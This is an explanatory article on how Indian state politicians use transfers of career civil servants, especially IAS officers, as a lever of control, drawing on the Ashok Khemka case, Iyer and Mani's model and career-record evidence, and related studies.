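# Politically directed transfers of civil servants as a lever of control

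## What is a transfer, and why does it matter to officials who cannot be dismissed?

A transfer is an order that moves an official from one post to another, usually at the same rank and pay. Every large administration issues them as people retire and offices open and close. But in many countries, a transfer is also one of the few things an elected politician can do to a career official. Laws that stop ministers from dismissing civil servants at will tend to leave them free to decide where those officials work, and some posts are far better than others. Much of the research on this power is about India, particularly the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the senior career civil service whose officers run the country's districts and the departments of its state governments.

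### One career in Haryana

Ashok Khemka joined the IAS in 1991 and served in Haryana, a northern state bordering Delhi. When he retired on 30 April 2025, he had held 57 postings in just under 34 years, according to The Week's *IAS officer Ashok Khemka superannuates* (2025). That is about one every seven months, and other counts are higher. Yet he kept rising in rank and retired as an Additional Chief Secretary, close to the top of a state's civil service.

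A transfer in October 2012 made Khemka nationally known. He was then in charge of land registration and land consolidation for Haryana. The Hindu obtained documents showing that on 8 October he called for the papers on a plot that Robert Vadra had sold to the property company DLF. Vadra was the son-in-law of the president of the Congress party, which then governed the state. The transfer order came on 11 October, but Khemka stayed in the post until the 15th. On the 12th he ordered an inquiry into Vadra's land dealings in four districts, and on his last day he cancelled the plot's "mutation", the entry in the land record that shows a change of owner. He had held the post for less than three months, although a 2010 government notification set a minimum tenure of two years. The Hindu also reported that his next post, at the state's seeds corporation, had previously been held by someone 12 years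 his junior.

The Haryana government disputed this account. According to NDTV's *Haryana govt refutes IAS officer Ashok Khemka on Vadra-DLF deal* (2012), officials pointed out that Khemka had himself gone to court to give up a second office, Special Collector, which by tradition went to the same person as the first. They accused him of linking the transfer to steps he took only after it. Khemka replied that he had asked to give up only the Special Collector post, which was below his rank. The papers from 8 October undermine the government's chronology, but they can't establish why anyone signed the transfer order. Vadra denies wrongdoing in the land deal. Rediff's *Robert Vadra to Appear in Court Over Haryana Land Deal Case* (2026) reported in April 2026 that a court had summoned him in a money-laundering case over it.

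Chief Ministers (the elected heads of Indian state governments) from more than one party transferred him. NDTV's *Haryana IAS officer, who cancelled DLF-Vadra deal, transferred 43 times* (2012) attributes at least 18 of the transfers to Bhupinder Singh Hooda, 12 to Om Prakash Chautala, about eight to Bhajan Lal and six to Bansi Lal. These counts are approximate, since they add up to one more than NDTV's own total. Although Chautala and Bhajan Lal had both transferred him, Chautala's party and Bhajan Lal's son denounced the 2012 transfer.

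In April 2013, after Khemka had reported irregularities at the seeds corporation, the government sent him to the state archives, according to The Peninsula. Under the next government, led by the Bharatiya Janata Party, he lasted four months as transport commissioner, during which he refused fitness certificates to oversized trucks and the truckers went on strike. After his 53rd transfer, in 2019, he wrote that "the reward for honesty is humiliation", as Scroll.in reported. He was posted to the archives four times in all, according to The Week's *With just 5 months to retire IAS officer Khemka finally posted* (2024), and in January 2023 he wrote from there to the Chief Minister to complain that he had too little work while colleagues handled several departments at once.

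### What a state government cannot do to an IAS officer

The IAS is small, with roughly 4,800 officers in January 2015, when the government of India employed some 3.3 million people (Vaishnav and Khosla, 2016, *The Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data*). Independent India kept the basic structure of its British-era predecessor, the Indian Civil Service, which had 1,032 members at its peak in 1931. IAS officers hold the top jobs in state and central departments, in state-owned companies and in the districts. The District Officer, also called the Collector or District Magistrate, is responsible for a district's law and order, disaster relief, development programmes and some judicial work. The median district had 1.5 million people in 2001.

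In *Traveling Agents*, the economists Iyer and Mani describe a personnel system that excludes politicians from nearly every stage. An independent commission recruits most officers through a highly competitive national examination. The rest, at most a third of the officers in a state, are promoted from the state's own civil service. A mechanical rule assigns each new examination recruit to a state, where they typically spend most of their career. Starting with the top-ranked candidate, the rule gives recruits their home state if they asked for it, unless the state needs no officers, the last officer it received was a native, the place must go to a disadvantaged group, or the state already has too many high-ranked entrants. Everyone else goes to the next available state in alphabetical order. Neither politicians nor recruits can do much to influence the assignment.

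Pay depends on rank, and independent Pay Commissions set the scales. Promotion depends on years of service at first and partly on merit later, and superior officers write the annual confidential reports. After about twenty years, a panel of senior bureaucrats decides who is fit for high posts in the central government. Officers may not join a party or take part in political events.

A state also cannot dismiss an IAS officer. Under Article 310 of the Constitution, the officer "holds office during the pleasure of the President", who is the head of the Indian union and not of any state. Under Article 311, no authority subordinate to the one that appointed the officer may dismiss or remove that officer. Iyer and Mani conclude that elected state politicians can neither dismiss nor demote the IAS officers who work for them.

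Protection against dismissal and demotion does not cover a move to another post at the same rank. A state government that can't sack the head of its finance department or cut that officer's pay can still send the officer to run youth affairs. In a similar case on 25 November 2026, the government of Uttarakhand moved an officer from mining and excise to Sports and Youth Welfare, one of 17 changes listed in Prokerala's *Uttarakhand govt reshuffles IAS, PCS and secretariat service officers* (2026). The officer remained a Secretary to the government. The government gave no reason for the change and may have had no ulterior motive, but the legal position would be the same if it had. When Khemka lost the transport post, a member of the Haryana government told NDTV (2015): "The government can post him anywhere. It is the government's prerogative."

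The Chief Secretary, the state's highest-ranking civil servant, signs transfer orders and reports directly to the Chief Minister. Telangana's Chief Secretary, for instance, issued the order that moved 12 senior officers on 28 October 2026, as Prokerala's *Telangana transfers 12 IAS officers including Jayesh Ranjan* (2026) reported. Officers can ask for particular posts, but Iyer and Mani report that such requests have very little effect. They also note that nearly all moves are within the state, or sometimes between the state and the central government, so an officer who falls out with one state's politicians can't expect to start again in another.

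Elections are the main interruption to this chain of command. During an election, the Election Commission, the national body that runs the vote, can order transfers itself. In March 2026 it replaced the Chief Secretary of West Bengal, according to News On AIR's *Election commission orders major administrative reshuffle in West Bengal* (2026). The Commission also bars a state from moving electoral officers once a revision of the voter roll has begun, as The Siasat Daily notes in *Major bureaucratic reshuffle in Bengal ahead of SIR, 17 IAS officers transferred*. In October 2025 the West Bengal government made public the transfer of 67 IAS officers and 460 state officers on the same day the Commission announced such a revision. The Tribune reported that the orders were dated three days earlier and went online in batches, some before the announcement and some after.

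### Routine, punitive and planned moves

Many transfers are routine. Someone retires or is promoted, and filling the vacancy opens another. A government may also just want different people in certain posts. Prokerala's *Kerala carries out major IAS reshuffle, 35 officers transferred* (2026) reported that the heads of Finance and Home swapped posts when the state moved 35 IAS officers on 2 November 2026. It is hard to say that either of them gained or lost by the swap.

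A punitive transfer is a move to a worse post, made because of the official's decisions or conduct. It is hard for outsiders to verify either that the post is worse or why the official was moved. In June 2025, for example, Rajasthan's government moved Akhil Arora out of the finance department after nearly five years and put him in charge of public health engineering, one of 62 changes in The Week's *Rajasthan govt transfers 62 IAS officers* (2025). On paper this looked like a move to a worse post, but by the following spring he was the senior officer in the Chief Minister's own office.

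Establishing why an official was transferred is harder still. After Tamil Nadu changed government in 2026, a police chief who had led the state's anti-corruption directorate became the vigilance officer of a dairy cooperative. The party now in power had complained about him to the Election Commission before the vote. The title of The South First's *Political vengeance or routine* suggests that people could read the new government's transfers either way, and a transfer order doesn't show which reading is right. A government that wants to punish an official has good reason to put his transfer in a long list, where it looks routine.

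Rotation is the planned, repeated replacement of the people who hold a post. Officers move on a schedule, regardless of the decisions they have made. Before major elections, the Election Commission has officials moved if they have served more than three years in the same place, and it keeps district magistrates out of any district where they served during the last state election. Outlook India's *EC Orders Transfer Of Officials In Bengal Serving For Over 3 years* describes this as an established norm. Such a rule determines who must leave and when, but not where they go next or who replaces them.

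### How often officers move

Khemka was transferred far more often than most officers. Iyer and Mani assembled the career histories of 2,800 IAS officers between 1980 and 2004. In any given year, an officer had a 53% chance of being transferred. The average stay in a post was 16 months, and only 56% of District Officers spent more than a year in the job. The Ministry of Personnel and the Fifth Pay Commission had both recommended postings of three to five years.

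An average stay of 16 months means 0.75 moves per officer per year. If every officer left after exactly 16 months, three in four would move in any one year. If a transfer were instead equally likely at any moment, regardless of how long the officer had been there, the share who moved at least once in a year would be 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%, which matches the observed figure. Other patterns could produce the same two figures, but they are what one would expect if postings had no real term. On the same assumption, only about one posting in ten would last three years.

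Newer figures are less complete. Mehta (2025), in *Governance Shuffle*, cites a 2024 study which found that key district officers in Uttar Pradesh averaged 1.3 years in a post, almost exactly the old national average. Even in Kerala, which Mehta presents as a model, they averaged only 2.7 years. National rules have set a two-year minimum since 2014, but Mehta, who heads an advocacy group that wants the rule enforced, thinks little has changed in practice.

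A single reshuffle can be very large. ThePrint's *Rajasthan govt transfers 25 district collectors in major bureaucratic rejig* (2026) reported that Rajasthan moved 65 IAS officers, 25 of them district collectors, late on 31 March 2026. The state has 41 districts, so well over half got a new collector that night. It was the fourth such list in about 40 days, and The Statesman's *Raj govt transfers 25 district collectors among 65 IAS officers* put the total at almost 175 IAS and police officers. Kota and Tonk had also been on the June 2025 list, so each district lost two collectors in little more than nine months.

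Officials in India were also transferred frequently under British rule. Iyer and Mani cite research showing that in 1936 two-thirds of all District Officers had been in their posts for less than a year. That figure counts time served so far, while the modern one counts whole stays, so the two aren't directly comparable. They also cite a Colonel Tweedie, who between 1879 and 1885 was posted to Gwalior three times, Baghdad and Ajmer twice each, Jodhpur once and Afghanistan twice. The British moved officers at this pace without any Chief Minister to please, so high turnover alone is weak evidence of political control. Better evidence would link transfers to politics, as Iyer and Mani do by showing that they rise after a state gets a new Chief Minister, or would link an officer's next post to the decisions made in the last one.

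Keeping officials in one place also carries risks. Over many years, an official can form profitable ties with the people under their authority, so reformers often recommend rotation as a safeguard against corruption. But even where a rule fixes the date of departure, someone still chooses the official's next post and successor, and that person may care a good deal about what officials decide. Rotation could then free officials from local interests while making them dependent on whoever assigns their posts.

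## How does the power to move officials become power over their decisions?

Suppose a minister wants a builder to get a land permit, and the law leaves the decision to one official whom the minister can't dismiss. The minister can still decide who holds that official's post, and for how long. The minister can fill the post with someone who would grant the permit anyway (selection), or let the current official know that they will lose the post if they refuse (threat). The minister can also find out how the official is likely to decide and, if they are likely to refuse, move them before they sign (timing).

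A transfer may work in more than one of these ways, but each has different requirements. Selection requires the scheduler (whoever decides which person holds which post, and when) to know what officials are like. A threat works only on officials who care where they are posted. Timing requires neither, but the scheduler must learn of a decision early enough to act.

### Selection: choosing who decides

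Iyer and Mani built a mathematical model of selection for the IAS. In the model, a politician's only power over officers is to assign them to important or unimportant posts. Officers value only the important posts, and there are too few of these for everyone.

Officers are either skilled or loyal to one of two parties. In an important post, a loyal officer produces output yL, such as roads, schools or other public benefits. A skilled officer produces yH = yL + θ, where θ varies among skilled officers and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

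The politician wants output that he can steer towards his own supporters. He controls all the output of his own party's loyalists, none of the output of the other party's loyalists, and a share s, between 0 and 1, of a skilled officer's output. Iyer and Mani illustrate this with a district that has money for seven schools. His own loyalist builds all seven where the politician wants them, while a loyalist of the other party may reject all his sites. A skilled officer builds where the need is greatest, which will suit the politician in some places. The
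 share s can also represent corruption, as the fraction of an officer's public funds that the officer passes on to the politician.

A skilled officer therefore gets the important post only if s·yH ≥ yL, where yH and yL are what the skilled officer and the loyalist can each produce on the same budget, and s is the share of the skilled officer's output that goes where the politician wants it. If the skilled officer would put four of every seven schools where the politician wants them, s is 4/7. The politician would then appoint this officer only if the officer could build at least seven schools for every four the loyalist could build.

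If yL is 1, the condition becomes θ ≥ 1/s − 1, and the share of skilled officers who meet it falls quickly as s falls:

| Share of a skilled officer's output that the politician controls (s) | Smallest θ that earns an important post | Skilled officers who qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | three-quarters |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | one third |
| 0.5 | 1 | practically none |

The public can lose a lot for a very small political gain. At s = 0.6, an officer with a θ of 0.6 would produce 1.6, of which the politician would control 0.96. He instead appoints a loyalist who produces 1, all of it under his control. The public loses 0.6 of output, and the politician gains 0.04.

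The exact figures depend on setting yL at 1 and on assuming that the politician cares only about control. If loyalists were less capable and produced only 0.5, half of the skilled officers would qualify even at s = 0.5. In their 2010 working paper, Iyer and Mani let the politician value total output as well. A politician who valued only output would have no political reason to transfer anyone. With equal weight on control and output, an s of 0.6 has the same effect as an s of 0.8 in the table, so three-quarters of skilled officers qualify.

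When the other party takes power, the new politician moves his predecessor's loyalists out of the important posts and puts his own in. He leaves the skilled officers where they are, because they passed a test that he would have applied himself. The model thus predicts a burst of transfers after a change of party, falling mostly on loyalists. (The career records that Iyer and Mani used to check this come in the next section.)

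Iyer and Mani extend the model to districts where local politicians belong to the ruling party and may also help the Chief Minister. If either a friendly local politician or a loyal officer is enough to get things done, the Chief Minister has little reason to replace the officer in a district with many allies. If both are needed, those are the districts where installing a loyal officer is useful. The two versions predict opposite patterns of transfers, so transfer records can help to decide between them.

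Selection should also become more tempting as a post's decisions become more valuable. Helms, Pandya and Sekhri (2025) found that after India opened up to more foreign investment in 2005, officials susceptible to political pressure became more likely to be transferred in the districts exposed to that investment, and more likely to land in posts with good opportunities for corruption. This looks like selection, although threats also work on officials who are open to pressure.

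### Why junior officers choose loyalty

Early in their careers, officers in the model choose between becoming skilled and relying on loyalty to the party whose ideology they share. Becoming skilled takes effort, though less for officers who start with more ability. A skilled officer with enough ability holds an important post whichever party governs, while a loyalist can hold one only when their party is in power, and may not get one even then.

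Suppose each party governs half the time and 60% of the ruling party's loyalists get important posts. A junior who chooses loyalty has a 30% chance of holding such a post at any given time. At s = 0.8, a junior who chooses skill has a 75% chance, which is worth a good deal of effort. At s = 0.6, the chance is 33%, and few people would spend years acquiring expertise for three extra percentage points. At s = 0.5, loyalty is the better choice even if acquiring skill takes no effort.

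This example holds the loyalists' chances fixed. In the full model, those chances fall as more juniors choose loyalty and compete for the same posts, so juniors above a certain initial ability still invest in skill and the rest don't. A politician's preference for loyalists therefore puts less productive people in some important posts today, and it also leads fewer officers to invest in skill.

Iyer and Mani argue that limits on transfers would raise officials' skill in the long run, because loyalty is less useful to an official if a new government can't quickly hand out the good posts. They don't dwell on the drawback that such limits would also keep the old government's loyalists in place for a while.

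### What the model leaves out

The politician in the model knows exactly how skilled and how loyal every officer is. Iyer and Mani defend this assumption by arguing that a state has at most a few hundred IAS officers at a time, and they serve there for decades. The assumption seems reasonable for the IAS, but less so for a service with tens of thousands of members.

The model also assumes that transfers have no downside and that all important posts are equally good. It therefore can't explain why anyone would be moved between two posts of similar importance, yet about three-fifths of the transfers in Iyer and Mani's data were of that kind. Some of these were presumably routine, and some may have mattered to the officer for reasons that a ranking of departments doesn't measure, such as which town the post was in.

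The model's most important omission is that no officer gives way to pressure. Once officers have become skilled or loyal, their type determines their decisions, whatever the politician might do to them. Iyer and Mani mention that a skilled officer might serve either party equally well (s = 1). If every officer did, changes of government would cause no transfers. Iyer and Mani set this case aside because it doesn't fit the transfers they observe.

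But fear could raise s part of the way towards 1. If the risk of a bad posting made skilled officers go along with the politician on 80% of their output instead of 60%, the share of them who qualify for important posts would rise from one third to three-quarters. A state where capable, non-partisan officers hold most of the top posts might therefore have a politician who respects expertise, or might equally have one who has found that experts comply when threatened with a bad posting.

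### Threat: changing what the official decides

An official who would refuse a request on its merits may still grant it to keep a good post. They gain by complying if

(rise in the chance of removal) × (value of the post) > (cost of complying).

The value of the post is how much better it is than the one the official would otherwise get. The downsides of complying include the risk of prosecution, any harm to the official's reputation and the discomfort of doing something they think is wrong.

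Suppose an official values staying in a post as much as ten months' pay, and refusing the minister would raise the chance of removal this year from 20% to 50%. The expected loss from refusing is 0.3 × 10, or three months' pay. The official will therefore comply if they would give up only two months' pay to avoid complying, but refuse if they would give up five.

The value of a post can reasonably be measured in pay. Indian civil servants would give up part of their income to work where they want, according to ThePrint's report on a working paper by Anustubh Agnihotri, Aditya Dasgupta and Devesh Kapur. Power matters too, and a big budget doesn't always bring it. The officers whom Iyer and Mani interviewed did not consider Education very prestigious, although it takes up to a fifth of a state's spending. Iyer and Mani think this is because most of the money is already committed to teachers'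 salaries, which leaves officers little to decide. Finance has a small budget but controls other departments' budgets. If officials value discretion, those who make the most important decisions have the most to lose from a transfer.

Frequent routine transfers weaken this kind of threat. An IAS officer already had a 53% chance of a transfer in any given year, so refusing a minister could raise that chance by at most 47 percentage points. But the same calculation applies to the official's next post, which a minister can influence even when everyone has to leave on a fixed date. Suppose an official who has complied has a 70% chance of a good next posting, against 30% for one who has refused. If the good posting is worth ten months' pay more than the bad one, refusing costs the official four months' pay on average.

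### Why a successful threat leaves no trace

If everyone gives in to a threat, the minister never has to carry it out. Imagine 100 officials, each of whom receives one improper request in a year. The routine chance of a transfer is 20%, and refusing raises it to 50% if the minister punishes refusals. For 60 of the officials, complying costs the equivalent of two months' pay, and for the other 40 it costs five. On average, the year would go like this:

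| Situation | Officials who comply | Officials transferred | Transfers caused by a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The minister doesn't punish refusals | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| The minister punishes refusals, and a post is worth ten months' pay | 60 | 32 | 12 |
| The minister punishes refusals, and a post is worth twenty months' pay | 100 | 20 | 0 |

A minister with no control and a minister with complete control both transfer 20 officials. Punitive transfers appear only in the middle row, where the threat works on some officials and fails on others. If the number of transfers in a state fell from 32 to 20, an outsider could not tell whether the minister had stopped punishing officials or no longer needed to. Transfer rates can therefore understate control, perhaps by a lot.

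This makes the theory hard to test, since both many transfers and few transfers seem to fit it. The economists Weingast and Moran dealt with a similar problem in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), which looked at the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Congress rarely held hearings on what such agencies did, and many observers concluded that the agencies ran themselves. Weingast and Moran replied that the better a "club behind the door" works, the less often anyone has to use it, so one would expect few hearings whether Congress controlled the agencies or they ran themselves.

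So Weingast and Moran looked at the FTC's decisions instead. To measure the politics of the senators on its oversight subcommittee, they used the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gave to the senators' votes. Between 1964 and 1976, the higher the subcommittee's ratings, the larger the share of FTC cases brought under a consumer-credit law that liberals favoured. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, and in 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings and Congress began to curb the agency. On their account, the FTC still had many cases under way that the old subcommittee had wanted and couldn't change course as fast as the subcommittee had, so the clash didn't show that the agency had escaped political control.

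Their evidence shows influence more clearly than it shows how that influence worked. Congress also affected the agency's budget and appointments, and the chairman who took over in 1977 had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee in the Senate, which is closer to influence through selecting officials than through threatening them.

By the same reasoning, punitive transfers should be most visible just after a change of government, when officials have yet to learn what the new minister wants or how far the minister will go. But the selection model also predicts a burst of transfers then, as the new government brings in its own people. So a rise in transfers after a change of Chief Minister can't show how much political control comes from choosing officers and how much from frightening them.

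### When postings work as rewards and when as threats

Agnihotri, Dasgupta and Kapur argue, according to ThePrint, that how transfers give power over officials' decisions depends on what the officials want. If they all want the same posts, whoever assigns postings can use those posts as "carrots" and make officials compete for them. If each official wants a different place, most often near home, whoever assigns postings can grant it and then threaten to take it away, which turns postings into "sticks".

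Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019), in *Making Moves Matter*, tested the use of postings as a reward for property tax inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan. They put inspectors into groups of about ten, with each inspector responsible for one tax area. They told some of the groups that at the end of the year the inspectors would choose among the group's areas in order of their results, best first. The promise alone raised the growth rate of tax revenue by 30 to 41%, so officials will work harder for a better posting.

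Under this scheme, an inspector's incentive to work hard depends on which areas the others want. If all ten rank the areas identically, moving up one place in the results earns an inspector the next better area. If all ten have different favourites, the incentive disappears because everyone gets their first choice however little they do. Most cases fall in between. Even if nobody else puts an inspector's favourite area first, a colleague who has lost out on their own first choice may take it. The incentive also depends on the gaps between competitors, because an inspector who is sure to finish first or last gains little from extra effort.

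Differing tastes destroy the incentive in Punjab but make control easier in India because of who decides the postings. Under the Punjab scheme, a published rule gave inspectors the best available area on their own list, and nobody could withhold it, as an Indian minister can. Suppose one official wants to work in the north of a state and another wants the south. Under the rule, both get their wish and have no reason to please anyone. A minister who can post officials as he likes would also give both their wish, but they have a reason to please him because they know he could swap them at any time.

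Threats also reach more people than rewards do. If 100 officials all want the same ten posts, 90 will be disappointed, and those with no realistic chance may stop trying. If they want 100 different posts, the minister can satisfy them all and so has something to take away from each. Khan and colleagues found that 53% of the inspectors ranked their current area as their favourite. A scheduler could not have offered these inspectors anything better within their group, but could have threatened to move any of them. The inspectors' preferences overall did overlap a little, with an average correlation of 0.22 between two inspectors' rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones.

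To use such threats well, a minister needs to know what each official wants. Inspectors in the Punjab scheme had no reason to misreport their preferences, because a false ranking of the areas could only get them a worse post. But an official who fears a punitive transfer has reason to hide which posting would hurt most. This may be hard to do in practice. Agnihotri found that mid-level officials in India's land administration have strong preferences about where they work and regularly lobby for them, which presumably reveals what they would hate to lose.

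### Timing: choosing when the official leaves

A scheduler who can't pick the successor, and whom nobody fears, can still affect a decision by choosing when to move the official who is about to make it. Suppose that seven in ten officials would approve a permit, and that each successor is drawn at random. If the scheduler does nothing, the chance of approval is 70%. If the scheduler can learn that the current official will refuse and replace them once, the chance rises to 91%. A second replacement, used if the successor would also refuse, raises it to over 97%.

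The calculation assumes that the scheduler learns of a refusal before it becomes final and that the decision can wait for a new official. The transfer must also take effect quickly. Whatever the reason for Ashok Khemka's transfer from his land post in Haryana, he stayed on for four days after the order, long enough to open the Vadra inquiry and cancel the DLF entry.

Politicians can also benefit from moving an official after a decision. A successor may be able to reverse it or may fail to follow it up, and the person who knows the case best is no longer there to object. If an official has started an inquiry that will take a year, a transfer in the second month may be enough to end it.

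It is hard to study whether transfers are timed around single decisions, because outsiders seldom know which decisions an official was handling. Elections are easier to study. IAS officers oversee the voter rolls, security at the polls and the counting of ballots, so a government facing a close vote might want to replace uncooperative ones beforehand. *Is There a Political Cycle in Bureaucrat Assignments?* (Iyer and Mani, 2007) looked for this in monthly records from 1980 to 2004 and found no rise in transfers before state elections. In the month after an election, however, transfers were about 55% higher than in ordinary months. In 1998 the Election Commission banned transfers of officers involved in running an election once it had been announced. The ban made no clear difference, since transfers had not been rising before elections anyway.

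This counts against the idea that governments commonly reshuffle officers at the last minute to influence a vote, but it doesn't rule out quieter methods. A government wouldn't need to move anyone just before the election if it had filled the key districts with loyalists two years earlier, or if its officers already feared it.

Fixed departure dates would stop whoever schedules transfers from removing an official in the middle of a case. They would also tell everyone how long to wait for a new official. If a minister or builder knows that a strict official must leave in June, and can hold back an application until July, the next official will decide it. Fixed dates therefore protect the decision only if someone other than the minister or builder controls when applications arrive.

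## What do the career records of Indian officers show?

India's Ministry of Personnel publishes the career history of every serving IAS officer, including the dates of each post. Iyer and Mani collected these histories from the ministry's website in late 2005 to test their model, in which politicians give the important posts to loyalists and to very able experts. They regarded most earlier research on the Indian bureaucracy, such as Frank de Zwart's book *The Bureaucratic Merry-Go-Round* (1994), as descriptive. The career records let them measure when transfers became more common and which officers and districts they affected.

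### How Iyer and Mani measured transfers

The main sample consists of 2,802 officers who entered through the national examination in or before 2000 and worked in 19 states that together held 96% of India's population. For each officer and each year from 1980 to 2004, Iyer and Mani recorded whether the officer started a new post, which gave them 54,798 observations. An officer who started three new posts in a year counts the same as one who started a single post, so the data understate how often the most mobile officers moved. The sample also excludes officers who had retired by 2005. That removes about a quarter of those recruited before 1979 but only 4% of later recruits, and leaving out everyone recruited before 1979 hardly changes the main results.

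Iyer and Mani interviewed several officers about which posts they value, and counted a department as important if most of those who ranked it thought so. Nine of 50 departments qualified: finance, Home (law and order), sales and excise taxes, public works, irrigation, industry, urban development, health, and food supplies. They also counted every District Officer post and every central government post as important. By this measure, officers spent about half their time in important posts. The measure is crude because it treats senior and junior jobs in Finance as equally important.

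The main test is a regression of this form:

chance of a transfer = officer's own average + year's average + c × (new Chief Minister) + other factors.

The number of interest is c, the extra chance of a transfer in a year when the officer's state gets a new Chief Minister. Including each officer's own average makes the regression compare officers with themselves in other years, so it doesn't matter that some move more than others throughout their careers. The year's average removes anything that affected the whole country at once. The other factors include the officer's experience and the timing of elections.

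### What happens when a new Chief Minister takes office

A new Chief Minister raised an officer's chance of being transferred by 5.1 percentage points, on a base of 53%. The true increase probably lies between 2 and 8 points, allowing for sampling error. Most of the extra transfers came in the first four months after the change, and nearly all were sideways moves. Transfers that came with a promotion barely increased.

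Only 54% of the new Chief Ministers came to power through an election. The rest took over at less predictable times, for instance when a government lost its majority or a party replaced its leader. Transfers rose almost as much after these changes (4.7 points) as after elections (5.5 points), so governments probably weren't just saving up routine transfers until after an expected change of leader.

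When a new Chief Minister also brought a new party to power, transfers rose by 7.6 points, compared with 3.7 points when the same party stayed in office. The model predicts a gap in this direction, though the gap could be due to chance. The 3.7-point rise is harder to reconcile with the model, in which a change of leader within a party causes no transfers. Iyer and Mani suggest that it occurs because officers are loyal partly to a party and partly to a person.

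Iyer and Mani's 2007 paper on elections suggests even more strongly that transfers depend on the Chief Minister rather than the party. It used a wider sample of 4,149 officers, including some promoted from the state civil services. They found that transfers rose by 4.2 points in years when an election produced a new Chief Minister, and didn't rise when the old one returned. When they tested changes of party and Chief Minister together, only the change of Chief Minister mattered. This is hard to establish with confidence, however, because an election that changes the party always changes the Chief Minister too.

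The same paper found that the jump in transfers in the month after an election was about three times as large after January 1998 (4.8 points) as before (1.6 points). The Election Commission banned pre-election transfers of officers involved in running the vote that month, so governments may have been catching up on moves they had postponed. Postponed moves probably explain only part of the increase, because transfers in the month before an election were only about 1.2 points below their normal level after 1998, which leaves few to catch up on.

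### Which officers a new Chief Minister moves

In the model, a new politician removes the other party's loyalists from important posts and leaves skilled officers alone. Iyer and Mani had no direct measure of skill, so they used each officer's rank within the year's intake after the entrance exam and initial training as a proxy. A new Chief Minister raised the chance of a transfer by 2.2 percentage points less for officers ranked in the top 20 than for everyone else. Among men only, the difference was 3.7 points. For officers in the top 30, the difference was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

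The top-ranked officers mostly avoided moves between important and unimportant posts, in either direction, which accounted for about 2 of the 2.2 points. This fits the model well, since a new government would use such moves to reward its own loyalists and sideline the old government's.

Rank at entry predicts some later differences between officers, though it is an imperfect guide to their ability twenty years later. Officers in the top 20 spent about two weeks longer in foreign training than others, against an average of 16 weeks, but their total time in training was not clearly different. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to pass the mid-career review for senior posts in the central government, which about 65% of the officers recruited between 1979 and 1987 passed.

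Yet over their whole careers, top-ranked officers held important posts no more often than the others. Iyer and Mani take this as evidence that loyalty is an alternative route to success, but the result would look much the same if governments ignored examination rank when filling these posts. The measure can detect fairly small differences: women held important posts 5.5 percentage points less often than men, and officers serving in their home states held them 3.1 points less often than outsiders. So rank probably has little effect on an officer's average posting, but that doesn't prove that lower-ranked officers made up for their rank through loyalty.

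When the Chief Minister changed, working in their home state added 3.9 points to an officer's chance of a transfer, a larger effect than rank had. A new Chief Minister raised the chance of a transfer by 1.8 points for a top-20 officer from elsewhere and by 7.9 points for a lower-ranked officer in their home state. Iyer and Mani suggest that local officers' knowledge of the language and culture may help them become experts, but that these officers also find it easier to build ties with state politicians.

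Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2021), in *Organization of the State*, studied how serving in their home state affects IAS officers' performance. They suggest that local officers may be easier for the political elite to capture and may have more opportunities to take bribes. ThePrint reports that officers who served at home had shorter postings and more transfers, which the study treated as signs of political interference. The negative effect of serving at home was largest in Karnataka, Bihar and Gujarat. Because a mechanical rule largely decides who serves at home, the difference is unlikely to come from weaker officers choosing to stay there. The frequent transfers are still ambiguous, because a government might move local officers who have become too close to its rivals, or whose local ties make them useful elsewhere.

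### Caste as a measure of loyalty

Loyalty is even harder to measure than skill. Iyer and Mani looked at Uttar Pradesh, where in the 1990s most parties appealed to voters by caste, and at Uttarakhand, which was part of it until 2000. They obtained the caste of 80% of the directly recruited officers in the two states. They matched the Samajwadi Party with Yadavs, other Backward Castes and Muslims, the Bahujan Samaj Party with the Scheduled Castes, and the Bharatiya Janata Party with the Forward Castes. They treated officers as closer to the government when the Chief Minister's party had its base in their group.

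When that was the case, an officer was nearly 7 percentage points more likely to hold an important post. This compares the same officer under different governments, so a permanent difference in ability between castes can't explain the gap. Of all the results, this is the most direct evidence that politicians use postings to favour particular people.

Caste patterns in appointments are weaker evidence that Chief Ministers control what their appointees decide. A Chief Minister might appoint officers from a caste to please its voters, who like to see their own people in high office, and ask nothing of the officers in return. A shared caste also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Bhavnani, Lee and Prillaman (2024), in *Coethnic Rivalry and Solidarity*, studied how quickly Indian bureaucrats approved politicians' local projects, and argue that sharing a caste category can produce rivalry as well as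 solidarity. When resources are scarce, they expect solidarity mainly in groups with a history of successful political mobilisation. Several castes in Uttar Pradesh had mobilised behind winning parties by the 1990s, so caste may be a better guide to loyalty there than in much of India.

### Why it matters which districts get a new officer

A rise in transfers under a new leader may be innocent. The columnist Cherian, in *In Bihar, When Netas Move, Babus Follow*, points out that government runs on trust as well as rules, and that a politician in a new place would rather work with officers who already understand him. A new leader might also be testing which officers suit which posts. *The Civil Services as Scapegoat* (2019) suggests a less flattering motive, that new governments want to show they are in charge. It cites the mass transfers that new governments carried out in Madhya Pradesh,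 Rajasthan and Chhattisgarh in December 2018.

Iyer and Mani built a second dataset on District Officers to separate political control from the innocent explanations. It covers 356 districts from 1985 to 2004 and draws on the career records and the government's printed lists of who held each post. A district contains about ten state electoral constituencies on average, so all, some or none of its legislators may belong to the Chief Minister's party.

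On average, a new Chief Minister raised the yearly chance that a district would get a new District Officer by 8.4 percentage points, on a base of 52%. The estimates below show that the increase depended heavily on the local legislators.

| Change of leader | Increase where no local legislator belongs to the new leader's party | Increase where all of them do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any new Chief Minister | 13.8 points | 3.7 points |
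| New Chief Minister from a new party | 23.2 points | 7.5 points |
| New Chief Minister from the same party | 4.9 points | 5.6 points |

The 3.7 points in the first row are small enough to be due to chance, as are both figures in the last row.

Transfers are concentrated in districts where the Chief Minister has no political allies. This fits the version of Iyer and Mani's model in which a friendly legislator can stand in for a loyal officer, and they conclude that Chief Ministers see the two as substitutes. A Chief Minister who just wanted a familiar team, or was trying officers out in different posts, would have no reason to focus on those districts.

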